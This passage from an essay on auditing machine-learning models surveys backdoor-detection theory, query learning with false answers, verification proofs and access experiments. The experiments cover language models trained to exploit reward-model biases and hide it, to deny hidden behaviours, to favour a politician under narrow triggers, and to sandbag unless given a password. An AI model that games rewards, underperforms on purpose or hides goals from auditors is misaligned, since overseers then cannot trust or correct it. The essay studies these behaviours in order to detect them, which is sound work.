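If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing on general programs, represented as Boolean circuits of polynomial size. In the hard case, the original and altered circuits differ on only one input, so a defender with unlimited time would almost always win. The efficient defender fails even though it has the complete code and, half the time, the trigger. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether efficient defence is possible for shallow circuits, which are hard to learn under a cryptographic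 assumption.

### One run of a decision tree

For decision trees, a defender can do far better than learning. Suppose the tree has at most 1,000 leaves, all combinations of 40 yes/no features are equally likely, and the attacker may alter fewer than one input in 10 billion, or about 110 of the 1.1 trillion. The defender runs the tree once on the suspicious input, counts the different questions on the input's path, and flags the input if there are 17 or more.

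A leaf that comes after 17 questions covers one input in 131,072. Even if all 1,000 leaves of the original tree were that deep, together they would cover less than 1% of inputs, so a random input rarely reaches a leaf that deep. This makes false alarms rare and means that the trigger almost always has a path of at most 16 questions in the original tree.

If the trigger's path in the altered tree also had at most 16 questions, the two paths together would fix at most 32 features. At least 2⁸, or 256, inputs would then follow both paths and get different verdicts from the two trees, more than the attacker may alter. So the trigger's path in the altered tree must have at least 17 questions, and the defender wins at least 99% of the time.

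Unlike the voting detector, which treats the model as a black box, this method depends on how the tree computes its output. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic. The method has little practical benefit for trees, since an auditor who has the tree can already list all its leaves. The hope is that a similar defence might work for models that can't be searched exhaustively.

A defence that looks for rare internal patterns may not be easy to extend to formulas. Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, of two formulas that differ on a single input, the trigger. On random inputs, every gate of the altered formula receives every possible pattern of signals at least one time in eight, so a defender looking for rare patterns finds nothing unusual. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form does reveal the trigger.

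### Flagging an input or clearing a model

Certifying that a model has no trigger can therefore be infeasible even when it is easy to flag the trigger when it arrives. The password argument shows that certifying the 40-feature filter by queries is infeasible. But a voting detector can learn from small samples that the filter almost always answers "safe", and flag the one input on which it doesn't. This works because the filter's ordinary behaviour is easy to learn. Obfuscating the filter's code wouldn't prevent it, because the detector uses only outputs.

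But the guard has to stay in place as long as the model is in use. An auditor who tests the model before release and then leaves can't flag anything, and the absence of alarms so far is no evidence that the model is clean.

It may even be possible to remove a trigger's effect without finding out whether the model has one. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results. The chance that all three answers are right is at least 55%, so the majority result over many choices of u is almost certainly correct, even though the user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong.

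They extend this to regression tasks where the true values are close to a linear function or a polynomial, and to classification tasks where the true labels are close to a function with a few large Fourier coefficients, such as a shallow decision tree. They let the attacker choose which input to target, which is more realistic than a random trigger. But the method requires the function the model is supposed to predict to be simple, which is a strong assumption for the tasks people give to large networks. The corrected answers are accurate on average, but not necessarily right on the targeted input. The method needs only queries, plus correctly labelled examples in some versions.

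Waiting for the input can also help against attackers who haven't tampered with the model but search for inputs that fool it. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) construct, under several cryptographic assumptions, a task with many valid answers per input. On this task, a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input withstands attackers that defeat every fixed model trained with the same budget. They built the task for the proof, so how much this helps on ordinary tasks is an empirical question.

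### Does ordinary training hide anything?

An obvious objection to the negative result about circuits is that ordinary training doesn't obfuscate. Christiano and colleagues agree that training is unlikely to produce anything like their construction. They are interested in triggers partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well when there are signs that it is in training and badly when those signs are missing, without anyone having planted that behaviour.

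One reply is that a trained network can be obfuscated in a looser sense. ARC wrote in 2024 that most trained networks remained largely obfuscated to the people trying to understand them. I think that's a fair reply to someone who dismisses the theorem altogether, but it applies the theorem to trained networks only by analogy.

 The difficulty of reading networks shows that hidden behaviour is possible in practice, without showing that any particular network is beyond efficient inspection.

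The voting detector works because fresh samples usually miss a randomly placed trigger. If training itself produced the bad behaviour, the trigger isn't random, and a new network trained on the old one's outputs might pick up the same behaviour. ARC therefore doubts that the detector would transfer to such cases, and has more hope for mechanistic defences.

ARC also suggests that a record of how a model was trained could make detection feasible where the finished weights are not enough. The suggestion is based on an analogy with the construction for circuits, in which the attacker starts from a secret key and a defender who had the key could easily recognise the trigger. Nobody has proved that training records help with trained networks, but the possibility is a reason for auditors to ask for them as well as the weights.

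*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) makes the objection more precise. Suppose an attacker can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples, and wants the model to misbehave on every input that satisfies some secret rule. For the attack to work on new inputs, the model has to learn the rule from the labelled examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule just as accurately. So if a rule is too hard for any efficient defender to learn, the attacker can't install it this way either.

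Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. One rule depended on whether the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy on new lists, and the defender's copies of the rule were 85% to 93% accurate. Another rule used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The attacker's models partly memorised their training examples, but on new lists both sides were correct about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

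The theorem doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the randomness used in training. It also assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggers, whereas an auditor usually doesn't know whether any triggers exist. In one experiment, Kaneko had the defender use the attacked model to search for likely triggers. This worked well for rules that required up to eight particular strings to appear together, but mostly failed at ten. The search also looked for inputs that produced one known sentence, and an auditor investigating an unknown failure wouldn't know which sentence to look for.

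## When the audited company controls the answers

The company controls both the answers its interface returns and the weights file it sends to an auditor. The results so far assume true answers about one fixed model. Yan and Zhang's manipulation-proof estimates allow for a new model after the audit but still assume truthful answers during it.

Suppose the interface to the 40-feature filter returned "safe" for all 1.1 trillion inputs, including the secret combination. An auditor who tried every input would learn only how the interface behaves. To check the answers, the auditor needs evidence that the company doesn't control, such as an independent sample of real decisions.

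### Missing and false answers

Learning theorists first studied faulty answers because people make mistakes. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes an attempt to teach a neural network to read handwritten digits using membership queries. The attempt failed because the algorithm kept querying blurry images halfway between a 5 and a 7, which people labelled inconsistently.

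A limited membership query returns either the right answer or "I don't know", while a malicious one may return a false answer. In both cases an adversary chooses up to ℓ inputs that get these faulty answers. Asking again about the same input gives the same answer, so repetition doesn't help. Equivalence queries still get true answers.

Take a lending tool with 40 yes/no features that approves anyone who satisfies at least one of five conjunctions, where every condition requires a "yes". The algorithms of Angluin and colleagues learn it exactly with at most the following numbers of queries:

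| Faulty answers | Membership queries | Equivalence queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 6 |
| "I don't know" on 10 inputs | 600 | 16 |
| False answers on 10 inputs | about 332,000 | 416 |

These are upper bounds, and the paper leaves open whether a better algorithm could bring the last row closer to the second.

A more general method works for any class that is learnable from true answers and whose descriptions grow only a little when a few exceptions are added. Decision trees and finite automata are both such classes. In a decision tree, changing the verdict on one input adds at most one question per feature. The auditor runs the usual learning algorithm and keeps a list of all counterexamples. If a counterexample contradicts an earlier answer, that answer was false, so the auditor restarts the algorithm and uses the list to answer its queries wherever possible. Each restart exposes at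 least one new false answer, so there are at most ℓ restarts.

For some other classes, a few missing answers can greatly increase the number of queries an auditor needs. Suppose there are 1,024 blocks of 11 inputs each, the model approves exactly one of these inputs, and ten yes/no questions reveal which block it is in. With true answers, 20 queries are enough. If the company answers "I don't know" to each of the first ten questions, the auditor may need 11,263. An audit report should therefore list which questions the company declined to answer, because the number of refusals alone is a poor guide to how much they hindered the audit.

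False answers can hinder an auditor more than refusals. In another class from the paper, an auditor who gets five refusals needs at most 52 queries, but one who gets five false answers can need at least 15,503. Omissions do much less harm when they are random than when the company chooses them. Angluin and Slonim show in *Randomly Fallible Teachers* that an auditor can still learn rules like the lending tool's in polynomial time when half of the answers are missing at random.

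All the positive results about false answers depend on equivalence queries being answered truthfully. Without that, a company whose false answers fit some other model in the class would lead the auditor to that model, and no further query would reveal the mistake. Replacing equivalence queries with random tests doesn't help if the same interface answers the tests. But applicants know what decisions they received, and one decision that contradicts the interface's answer shows that something is wrong.

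### Proving a claim to an auditor

Suppose a company defends a credit model's 15% error rate by claiming that no model of the same type could do better. The auditor can measure the error rate on a sample, but checking the company's claim seems to require finding the best model of that type.

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, ask whether the company can prove the claim more cheaply than that. In their setting, called PAC verification, the company proposes a model and exchanges messages with an auditor who has their own labelled examples. Let L(h) be the error rate of model h and L(H) the lowest error rate in the class H. The protocol must satisfy two conditions, each with high probability:

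- Completeness: if the company follows the protocol, the auditor accepts a model h with L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε.
- Soundness: whatever the company does, even with unlimited computing power, the auditor either rejects or ends up with such a model.

If the auditor already knows that some model in the class is almost perfect, a sample is enough to check the proposed model. Checking is harder when every model in the class might be poor.

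If a model predicts repayment from a single cut-off on a credit score, the company can give a short proof that no cut-off has an error rate below a certain level. Suppose 15% of all borrowers score below 500 and repay, and another 15% score above 600 and default. A cut-off of 600 or lower gets the whole second group wrong, and a higher one gets the whole first group wrong, so every cut-off has an error rate of at least 15%. The company only has to name the two groups, and the auditor can check their sizes with a modest sample.

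Suppose a bank has d branches, each with its own cut-off. Learning good cut-offs takes on the order of d examples. To verify the company's claim, the auditor can test whether the whole distribution matches the one the company described, without estimating the sizes of all 2d groups separately. This test needs only about √d examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10,000 branches, that is roughly a hundredth as many examples as learning takes. The guarantee is somewhat weaker, because the accepted model's error may be up to twice the lowest possible, plus ε. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that learning to this weaker standard would still take about d examples.

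They also construct a class for which verifying takes about as many examples as learning. It contains randomly chosen functions that each answer "no" on exactly half of about d² inputs. In the hard case the right answer is always "yes", so the best function is the one whose "no" inputs come up least often. Checking that a function is nearly the best takes on the order of d examples, whatever the company says, because the auditor has to find out which inputs are common.

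Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, reports a later result that verification takes at least on the order of √d/ε² examples for every class of VC dimension d, compared with d/ε² for learning. Proofs of this kind can therefore reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about √d at most.

A company can also run queries for an auditor who has only random records. The auditor runs the decision-tree learning algorithm that searches for large Fourier coefficients, but sends its queries to the company. The auditor constructs the queries so that the records already contain the answers to a random subset, then checks the company's answers on that subset. The company can't tell which queries are in it. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) improves on this protocol and extends the approach to other classes. If all inputs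 are equally likely and a tool's decisions depend on only k of its features, the auditor needs on the order of 2ᵏ random examples, however many features there are.

### Sharing the work of measuring an average

Most audits estimate something simpler, such as an error rate or the share of harmful replies. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how an auditor can leave most of the grading to the company.

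Suppose the auditor draws 4,600 random prompts, enough to estimate the share of harmful replies to within 0.02. The company grades the model's replies to all of them, and the auditor then reruns the model on 150 of the prompts, chosen at random, and grades those replies. If the share the company reports for the 4,600 prompts is off by more than 0.02, the company misreported more than 2% of the grades, and the 150 checks have a 95% chance of including at least one of those. Sampling error and undetected misreporting can each contribute 0.02, so the auditor knows the share of harmful replies to within 0.04.

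For a margin g, the auditor makes on the order of 1/g evaluations instead of 1/g². Couteau and colleagues prove that the auditor still needs about 1/g² fresh inputs, unless both parties can generate inputs with a shared program. The reduction in evaluations therefore matters most when prompts are easy to obtain and expert graders are expensive. Two graders may honestly disagree about what counts as harmful, and the protocol tolerates this as long as their average disagreement is below g/2.

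The auditor can do even less work with two rival helpers, if at least one is honest. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) consider an auditor who must choose the more accurate of two models. The auditor sends the same sample to both helpers and asks for the models' outputs and the correct answers. If the helpers disagree anywhere, the auditor checks one disputed value and then relies on the helper who got it right. This takes a single query, but one helper must be a rival with enough access to contradict the company.

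These protocols can expose false claims about a model's performance, but they assume that the auditor's own queries reach the right model. Couteau and colleagues also explicitly assume that nobody modifies the model during the process.

### Do two interfaces serve the same model?

The sixth audit goal was to confirm that the tested model is the deployed one. An auditor with only query access can treat this as a statistical problem, as *Model Equality Testing* (2024) does. The auditor sends the same prompts, with the same sampling settings, to a reference copy and to the public interface, then tests whether the two sets of replies come from the same distribution.

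The tests in the paper use a kernel, a function that scores how similar two replies are. If both sets come from the same model, replies from different sets should be, on average, about as similar as replies from the same set. To judge whether a gap between these averages could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and recompute the gap each time. If the real gap is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the distributions differ.

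As with estimates of total variation distance, a difference may come from the software rather than a swapped model, and two models that differ only on a trigger will almost certainly pass the test. A result of "no difference" applies only to the prompts, interface and period tested, so it makes sense for auditors to collect replies through ordinary customer accounts and repeat the test over time.

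### Proofs about individual replies

The company can also use cryptography to prove which model produced a particular reply. It first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model's weights that the company can't later match to different weights. With each reply, it then supplies a proof that the committed model produced the reply from the given prompt. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights.

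*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) explains why simpler evidence is not enough for an outsider. A signed receipt is only the company's own statement. Trusted hardware can attest to what ran, but the outsider then has to trust the chip maker. Rerunning the request requires the weights, the full prompt and the random seed.

Proofs can be practical because checking a calculation is often easier than doing it. For example, one can check that a matrix C is the product of A and B by picking a random vector r and comparing A(Br) with Cr. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, this takes 75 million multiplications instead of 125 billion, and a wrong C almost never passes. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate checks of this kind and also have to cover the steps that aren't matrix products.

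Producing the proof still takes much longer than running the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a 4,096-token sequence from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, which is 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens. Each such proof costs about 6.4 cents, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak the weights of a closed model.

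The largest model in this work is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses about 16 billion for each token. Solberg reports that FlashProve, a zero-knowledge system from the AI company Anthropic, handles the model at about 111 tokens per second on one GPU. By default, each FlashProve proof checks one token, the model's most likely next word after a passage of 1,024 tokens. Song reports that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server takes to process the same text.

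Schemes that require less computing prove only a random sample of the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applied one to a 70-billion-parameter model, in a single run. Song's own system also uses sampling, and at its default settings a valid proof shows only that less than half of the computation was out of tolerance. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation takes 6.6 times as many samples.

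Sable and FlashProve also replace the model with an integer version, because their proofs need exact arithmetic. Ordinary language models use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary from run to run. In Solberg's tests on the 32-billion-parameter model, the two versions had the same most likely next token 86.3% of the time. The proof therefore describes the deployed model only if the company serves the integer version. Song avoids this problem by checking the ordinary floating-point computation to within a tolerance, but the full proofs so far are for much smaller models.

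A proof also covers only the computation it describes. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing systems prove a single run of the model, not the rest of the service, such as the tools an agent calls. A company could use the same technique to prove a committed model's score on a set of test questions without revealing the model's weights. But Goldwasser and colleagues note, about proofs of computation in general, that a correct calculation on badly chosen data is little evidence of a model's quality.

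### Tying a weight file to the service

What an auditor learns from the weights applies only to the file the auditor examined. If the auditor certifies from the weights that a 40-feature filter never fails, the certificate applies to the deployed filter only if the auditor can show that the company runs the same file.

A commitment can provide the link. The auditor computes it from the file and compares it with the one the proofs refer to. With Sable, anyone who has the weights can do this. A commitment designed to hide the weights also contains random values, which the company would have to disclose to the auditor.

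If the company serves an exact integer version and discloses the random seeds, an auditor with the file can rerun requests and compare the replies token by token, without needing proofs. With floating-point arithmetic, the comparison can only be approximate. Either way, the requests and replies should come from users, because the company's own log could differ from what users saw.

Checking every reply would be expensive, so an auditor might ask for proofs of 300 replies, chosen at random after the company has sent them. If all 300 proofs are valid, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at least 99% of replies came from the committed model. This would cost about $19 at Sable's price for 4,096 tokens, and it would be good evidence about the model's average behaviour. But the only reply that matters for the filter might be among the other 1%, so the certificate covers the whole service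 only if every reply has a proof.

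## Experiments that compare levels of access

Many of the theorems so far describe the hardest model in a class, but an auditor examines one particular model. To find out how much access matters in practice, researchers plant a known flaw or behaviour in a model, give auditors different kinds of access to the model, and count how often the auditors find the flaw or behaviour. The main experiments date from 2025 and 2026.

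### Activations, queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues made the most systematic comparison. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to audit models, and varied how much of the audited model a probe had access to, how many queries it got and how many parameters it had. The levels of access ranged from outputs alone to the activations of several hidden layers, starting with those nearest the output. No level included the weights, and the probes couldn't choose queries based on earlier answers.

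One task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, used 1,155 of them to train the probes, and tested the probes on 253 others. Each estimate used between 4 and 100 queries. Access to the activations reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for the larger probes, and using a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10.

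We would expect this from Hoeffding's inequality, since the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs. Weights can still be useful for the task, because an auditor who has them and a list of 10,000 applicants could run the model on the whole list instead of stopping at 100. The experiment used random queries, so it doesn't test Yan and Zhang's result that a few well-chosen queries can replace a large random sample.

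In another task, the company cheats by answering a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues picked that input so that the prediction flipped but the model seemed about as confident as before. They scored the probe by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random substituted response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. With only the yes/no prediction, the probe stayed at about 0.5 however much data or computing power it had. Access to the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer added another 0.06, and the first hidden layer added another 0.05, for an average of about 0.69.

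This agrees with the results on false answers, since a single yes/no prediction fits many classifiers. Activations help because those computed from the wrong input don't quite match the query. A company that expected this check might fake the activations too, which the experiment didn't test. An auditor with the weights could rerun each query and catch every such substitution.

The third task was to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model was instructed either to tell the truth or to deceive, and then had to say whether a statement was true. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction. With 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 it reached with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, it reached 0.98. Each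 further layer added 0.01 or less on average. Full access increased the AUROC by 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that weren't in their training data, such as a model's denial that it knows something a malicious user has asked about. The average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind of lie the probes for two of the models were no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts often made performance on these new kinds of lie slightly worse. A PAC guarantee also applies only to the distribution that the training examples came from, as with Srivastava's driver in the snow.

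The theorems about queries don't explain why a hidden layer helped so much, because they don't cover how a model computes its outputs. Hidden layers also may not have been necessary. A reply counted as a lie only if the model otherwise answered the same question correctly, and a black-box auditor could check that by asking again under neutral instructions. The probe could not query the model, so the experiment compares activations with a weak form of query access. Its charts of how the resources trade off also show the best of 64 runs on the test data, so they overstate what a single probe would achieve.

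### A language model that audits by querying

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra as an auditor that can choose and adapt its queries. They trained small networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with a brain haemorrhage, and planted a relationship in most of the networks, such as a risk that starts to rise once a laboratory value passes 6. They gave the auditor the weights in its prompt and no tools, a calculator that held the weights, or a calculator that returned only the network's predictions.

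Without a calculator and with a one-sentence general instruction, the auditor found the relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights, but in only four of six runs on networks with 3,457. With the calculator, it found the relationship in all 39 runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights, and 12 of those runs used predictions alone. In all three runs with the weights and all three without, it also identified women farmers over 65, who made up about 4% of patients, as a group whose deaths the training data under-recorded.

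These results illustrate that an auditor that can't do the arithmetic gets little out of the printed weights, even though they determine everything about the network. In another test, Liu and Yang rearranged the hidden units of two tiny networks and flipped the signs of half of them, which changes every weight but not the function each network computes. The auditor described the networks almost exactly as before. This disguise is far milder than cryptographic obfuscation, so the result doesn't bear on the theorems about hidden triggers.

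Weights can matter more than they did in this study. Its networks were smooth and had at most 20 inputs, so predictions at well-chosen points revealed most of their behaviour. If Liu and Yang had planted a flaw like the one in the 40-feature filter, the auditor with the weights would have had a huge advantage.

In a second study, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), Liu and Yang trained eight models on data from real patients in a large stroke trial, then made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. Some flaws lowered the predicted risk for a subgroup by one unit of log-odds, which turns a risk of 50% into 27%. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor or added a sudden step in the risk at some age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. GPT-6 Astra could get predictions for any inputs it chose but saw nothing else, and its prompt didn't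 mention planted flaws.

The language model found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, three for each model. All three failures were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversals. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24, and the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 80% to 99%. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the task found all 24 flaws. They knew the three kinds of flaw when they designed it, and the language model's prompt also named them, so neither result shows how well an auditor would find a flaw of an unknown kind.

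For two networks without planted flaws, the auditor also worked with the weights. Its descriptions had an R² of 0.951, compared with 0.947 from queries alone. An R² of 1 would mean that the description reproduces the network's outputs perfectly. The result is weak evidence because it covers only two networks, but it fits the earlier study.

All but one of the planted flaws changed the predictions for between 6% and 96% of patients. If a flaw affects 6% of patients, a random sample of about 50 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The exception, which reversed the effect of being unconscious, changed the predictions for only 1% of patients. An auditor will still see it by taking any patient and changing that one input from "no" to "yes", just as an auditor can learn a conjunction by changing one feature at a time. The results therefore agree with the theorems about simple classes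 and don't conflict with the password argument.

The auditor was much worse at recognising a sound model. It reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models with no planted flaw, so it can't certify that a model is sound. Over all runs, a program could check 1,089 of the reported problems, and 60% of these failed the test Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of the failures were real effects too small to pass, but 15% of the checkable reports described something the program couldn't find in the model at all. The false alarms are less harmful than these figures suggest, because anyone with query access can check each report, and the auditor listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful runs.

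Even an accurate description of the model taught the auditor little about the patients. The auditor listed 601 unexpected relationships in the models without planted flaws, and only 11% of these relationships held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs. An auditor who wants to know whether predictions are right needs data on outcomes, like the medical board in the work of Dwork and colleagues.

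### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. The model had learned to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores replies during training, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, the successful teams used the model's weights and training data, while the fourth had only API access.

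This game, which people often cite as evidence for white-box access, varied access to the weights and the training data together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Only one team was restricted to the API, so some of the difference could also be due to skill or luck.

A later experiment suggests what weights can do without the training data. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a language model, each with a known planted behaviour. They then trained one set of extra weights, called an adapter, that makes each copy describe its own behaviour when asked. An auditor can add the same adapter to an unknown model built on the same base and ask what it has learned. With the adapter, a replica of the model from the auditing game described 16 of its 52 planted behaviours, compared with 2 without it. But it never stated that it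 was optimising for the reward model's scores. This makes the training data a more plausible explanation for the teams' success, although one tool's failure doesn't prove that weights are insufficient.

Query learning theory could not have predicted this outcome because it has no counterpart to training data, but the result is consistent with ARC's suggestion about training records. No theorem implies that the API team had to fail. The model exploited the biases in its ordinary replies, so queries could reveal the evidence. The difficulty was recognising the common purpose behind those replies.

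### When better access gives worse results

Human auditing games are hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it 56 models to investigate. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly promoting a country's interests, and had also been trained not to confess it. The investigator could always use ordinary chat, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

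| Extra tool | What the auditor must be able to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat with the model | 35.5% |
| Many passages of raw text for the model to continue | Send text without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's part | Control the user's turn | 53.2% |
| Many replies that the auditor starts and the model finishes | Control the start of the reply | 51.6% |
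| Steering the model towards honesty | Change the activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals, and a second language model writes the varied prompts for them. When the investigator wrote its own prompts for the same three techniques, its success rate was about 35%, no better than with chat alone. So with raw text, the success rates of two auditors with identical access differed by more than 20 percentage points because one of them made better use of that access.

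The effect of the five white-box tools varied with how the models had been trained. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations and had the same training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

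This is consistent with the simulation argument, by which an auditor with the weights can do everything an auditor with queries can. That argument concerns the best possible auditor, and more information guarantees a better result only if the auditor knows what to ignore. This investigator had a limited budget and could waste it. For example, steering towards honesty often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which led the investigator to pursue false leads. In other runs, a tool showed the right evidence but the investigator didn't recognise it.

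The ranking may also change as tools improve. Shenoy and colleagues raised the investigator's success rate on the same 56 models to 59% with the introspection adapter, which requires access to the weights. They give 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for raw text, so the adapter's lead over black-box methods may be as small as one percentage point. An auditor must fine-tune many models from the same base to build such an adapter.

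Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) had similar results in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained models to use a piece of information, such as a secret word or the user's gender, while denying that they had it. An auditor that could write the first words of the model's reply did best in every setting. Tools for reading the model's internal states also helped, but less. Neither study shows that ordinary chat access is enough, because the successful "black-box" methods in both require control over parts of the conversation that a normal chat window doesn't offer.

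*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) also uses "black-box" to cover more than plain outputs. Its auditor has to work out which of 141 tasks somebody has tampered with in a fine-tuned model, and can see the next-word probabilities of both that model and the original. On 108 tampered models, these probabilities were a better guide than differences between the two models' internal states. Internal states put the right task in the top three every time only when the auditor also had clean fine-tuned models for comparison. In the terms used for AI audits, the method based on probabilities was grey-box, and its success fits the theory that probabilities can be far more informative than sampled words.

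### How much can an internal signal add?

An auditor can sometimes get the same information by asking the model to explain itself. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate the two sources. They fine-tuned 720 small language models to make yes/no decisions from ten named fields, using a secret decision tree that depended on one to four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation, and a third were not trained to explain. The auditor, also a language model, saw the decisions for ten random inputs and had to predict them for 90 others.

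When the explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were false or missing, gradient-based tools made predictions 3 to 5 percentage points more accurate. Three other families of interpretability tool also read the model's internals but gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues' analysis suggests that these tools mostly detected which fields were in the input and their values, rather than which fields influenced the decision.

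They also prove a limit on what any such tool can add. Let D be the record of queries and answers, V the model's explanation and W the output of the tool. Write A(D, V) for the best accuracy anyone could achieve on a new input from D and V, and A(D, V, W) for the best accuracy with the tool as well. Then

0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(I/2),

where I is the mutual information between W and the model's answer to the new input, given that input, D and V. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the record and the explanation already settle the answer, I is zero and no tool can help. A tool that supplies less than 0.005 nats (about 0.007 bits) can't improve accuracy by more than 5 percentage points.

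The bound applies to the best possible use of a tool. If a tool did not help in the experiment, it may have supplied no information, or the auditor may have been unable to use what it supplied.

Gradients helped far less here than they would with the linear lending tool, because these models follow decision trees. The experiment also does not show whether the auditor needed gradients at all, because the ten queries were random. The theorems on small decision trees suggest that an auditor who could choose the queries would do much better.

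### Triggers and hidden abilities

Most of the behaviours in these experiments are unlike a password because they appear in many conversations. One of the 14 behaviours in *AuditBench* is more like a password, because the model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this through ordinary chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when it had the model write the user's part of many conversations, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model produced users who mentioned working at Anthropic, and the investigator followed this up.

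The password argument assumes that answers to other inputs give no clue to the trigger. That is true of a filter that returns only "safe" or "fail", but a language model may include the trigger in the text it writes, so the argument is weaker when applied to language models.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favour one politician covertly under narrow conditions. Five black-box techniques, including having the model write the user's part, detected nothing unless the auditor already knew which politician to ask about. Each technique produced only 30 replies per model at each level of prior knowledge, so one that failed all 30 times could still have a success rate of up to about 10%. Still, the pattern fits the password argument, in which the auditor has to guess something specific before the answers become informative.

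Lamerton and Roger tested access to the training data, but not white-box tools. When one training example in eight was poisoned, a language model read 100 random examples and gave its highest rating for concern to seven, five of which were poisoned. The sample is small, and an attacker could try to disguise the poisoned examples, but the result is further evidence that access to training data may have made much of the difference in Anthropic's game.

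Hidden abilities are harder to detect than hidden habits, because a model that hides an ability may look just like a weaker one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute with five models, two of which had learned to underperform on tests unless a password or similar cue was present. The auditing team had the weights, but at first it could only prompt the models and read their activations, and it classified one of the five correctly. Once it could also retrain them, it classified two correctly.

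That is a poor result for white-box access, although the evidence from activations was right more often than the team trusted it to be. Retraining was the most useful technique. Training on a single correct worked example from a test was enough to bring out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove deception. Five models and one team are too few to establish a general detection rate. Query learning theory has no counterpart to this use of the weights, because retraining changes f, and the theorems concern what an auditor can find out about a fixed f.

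## What access laws and agreements give auditors

An auditor needs a model's weights to retrain it, and a company rarely hands them over unless a law or agreement obliges it to. Most existing arrangements give auditors much less access than this. The table shows the main arrangements as of early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Status | Access for the auditor | Audit goals it can serve |
|---|---|---|---|
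| New York City's Local Law 144 | In force | Records of past decisions, sometimes test data | Estimating averages |
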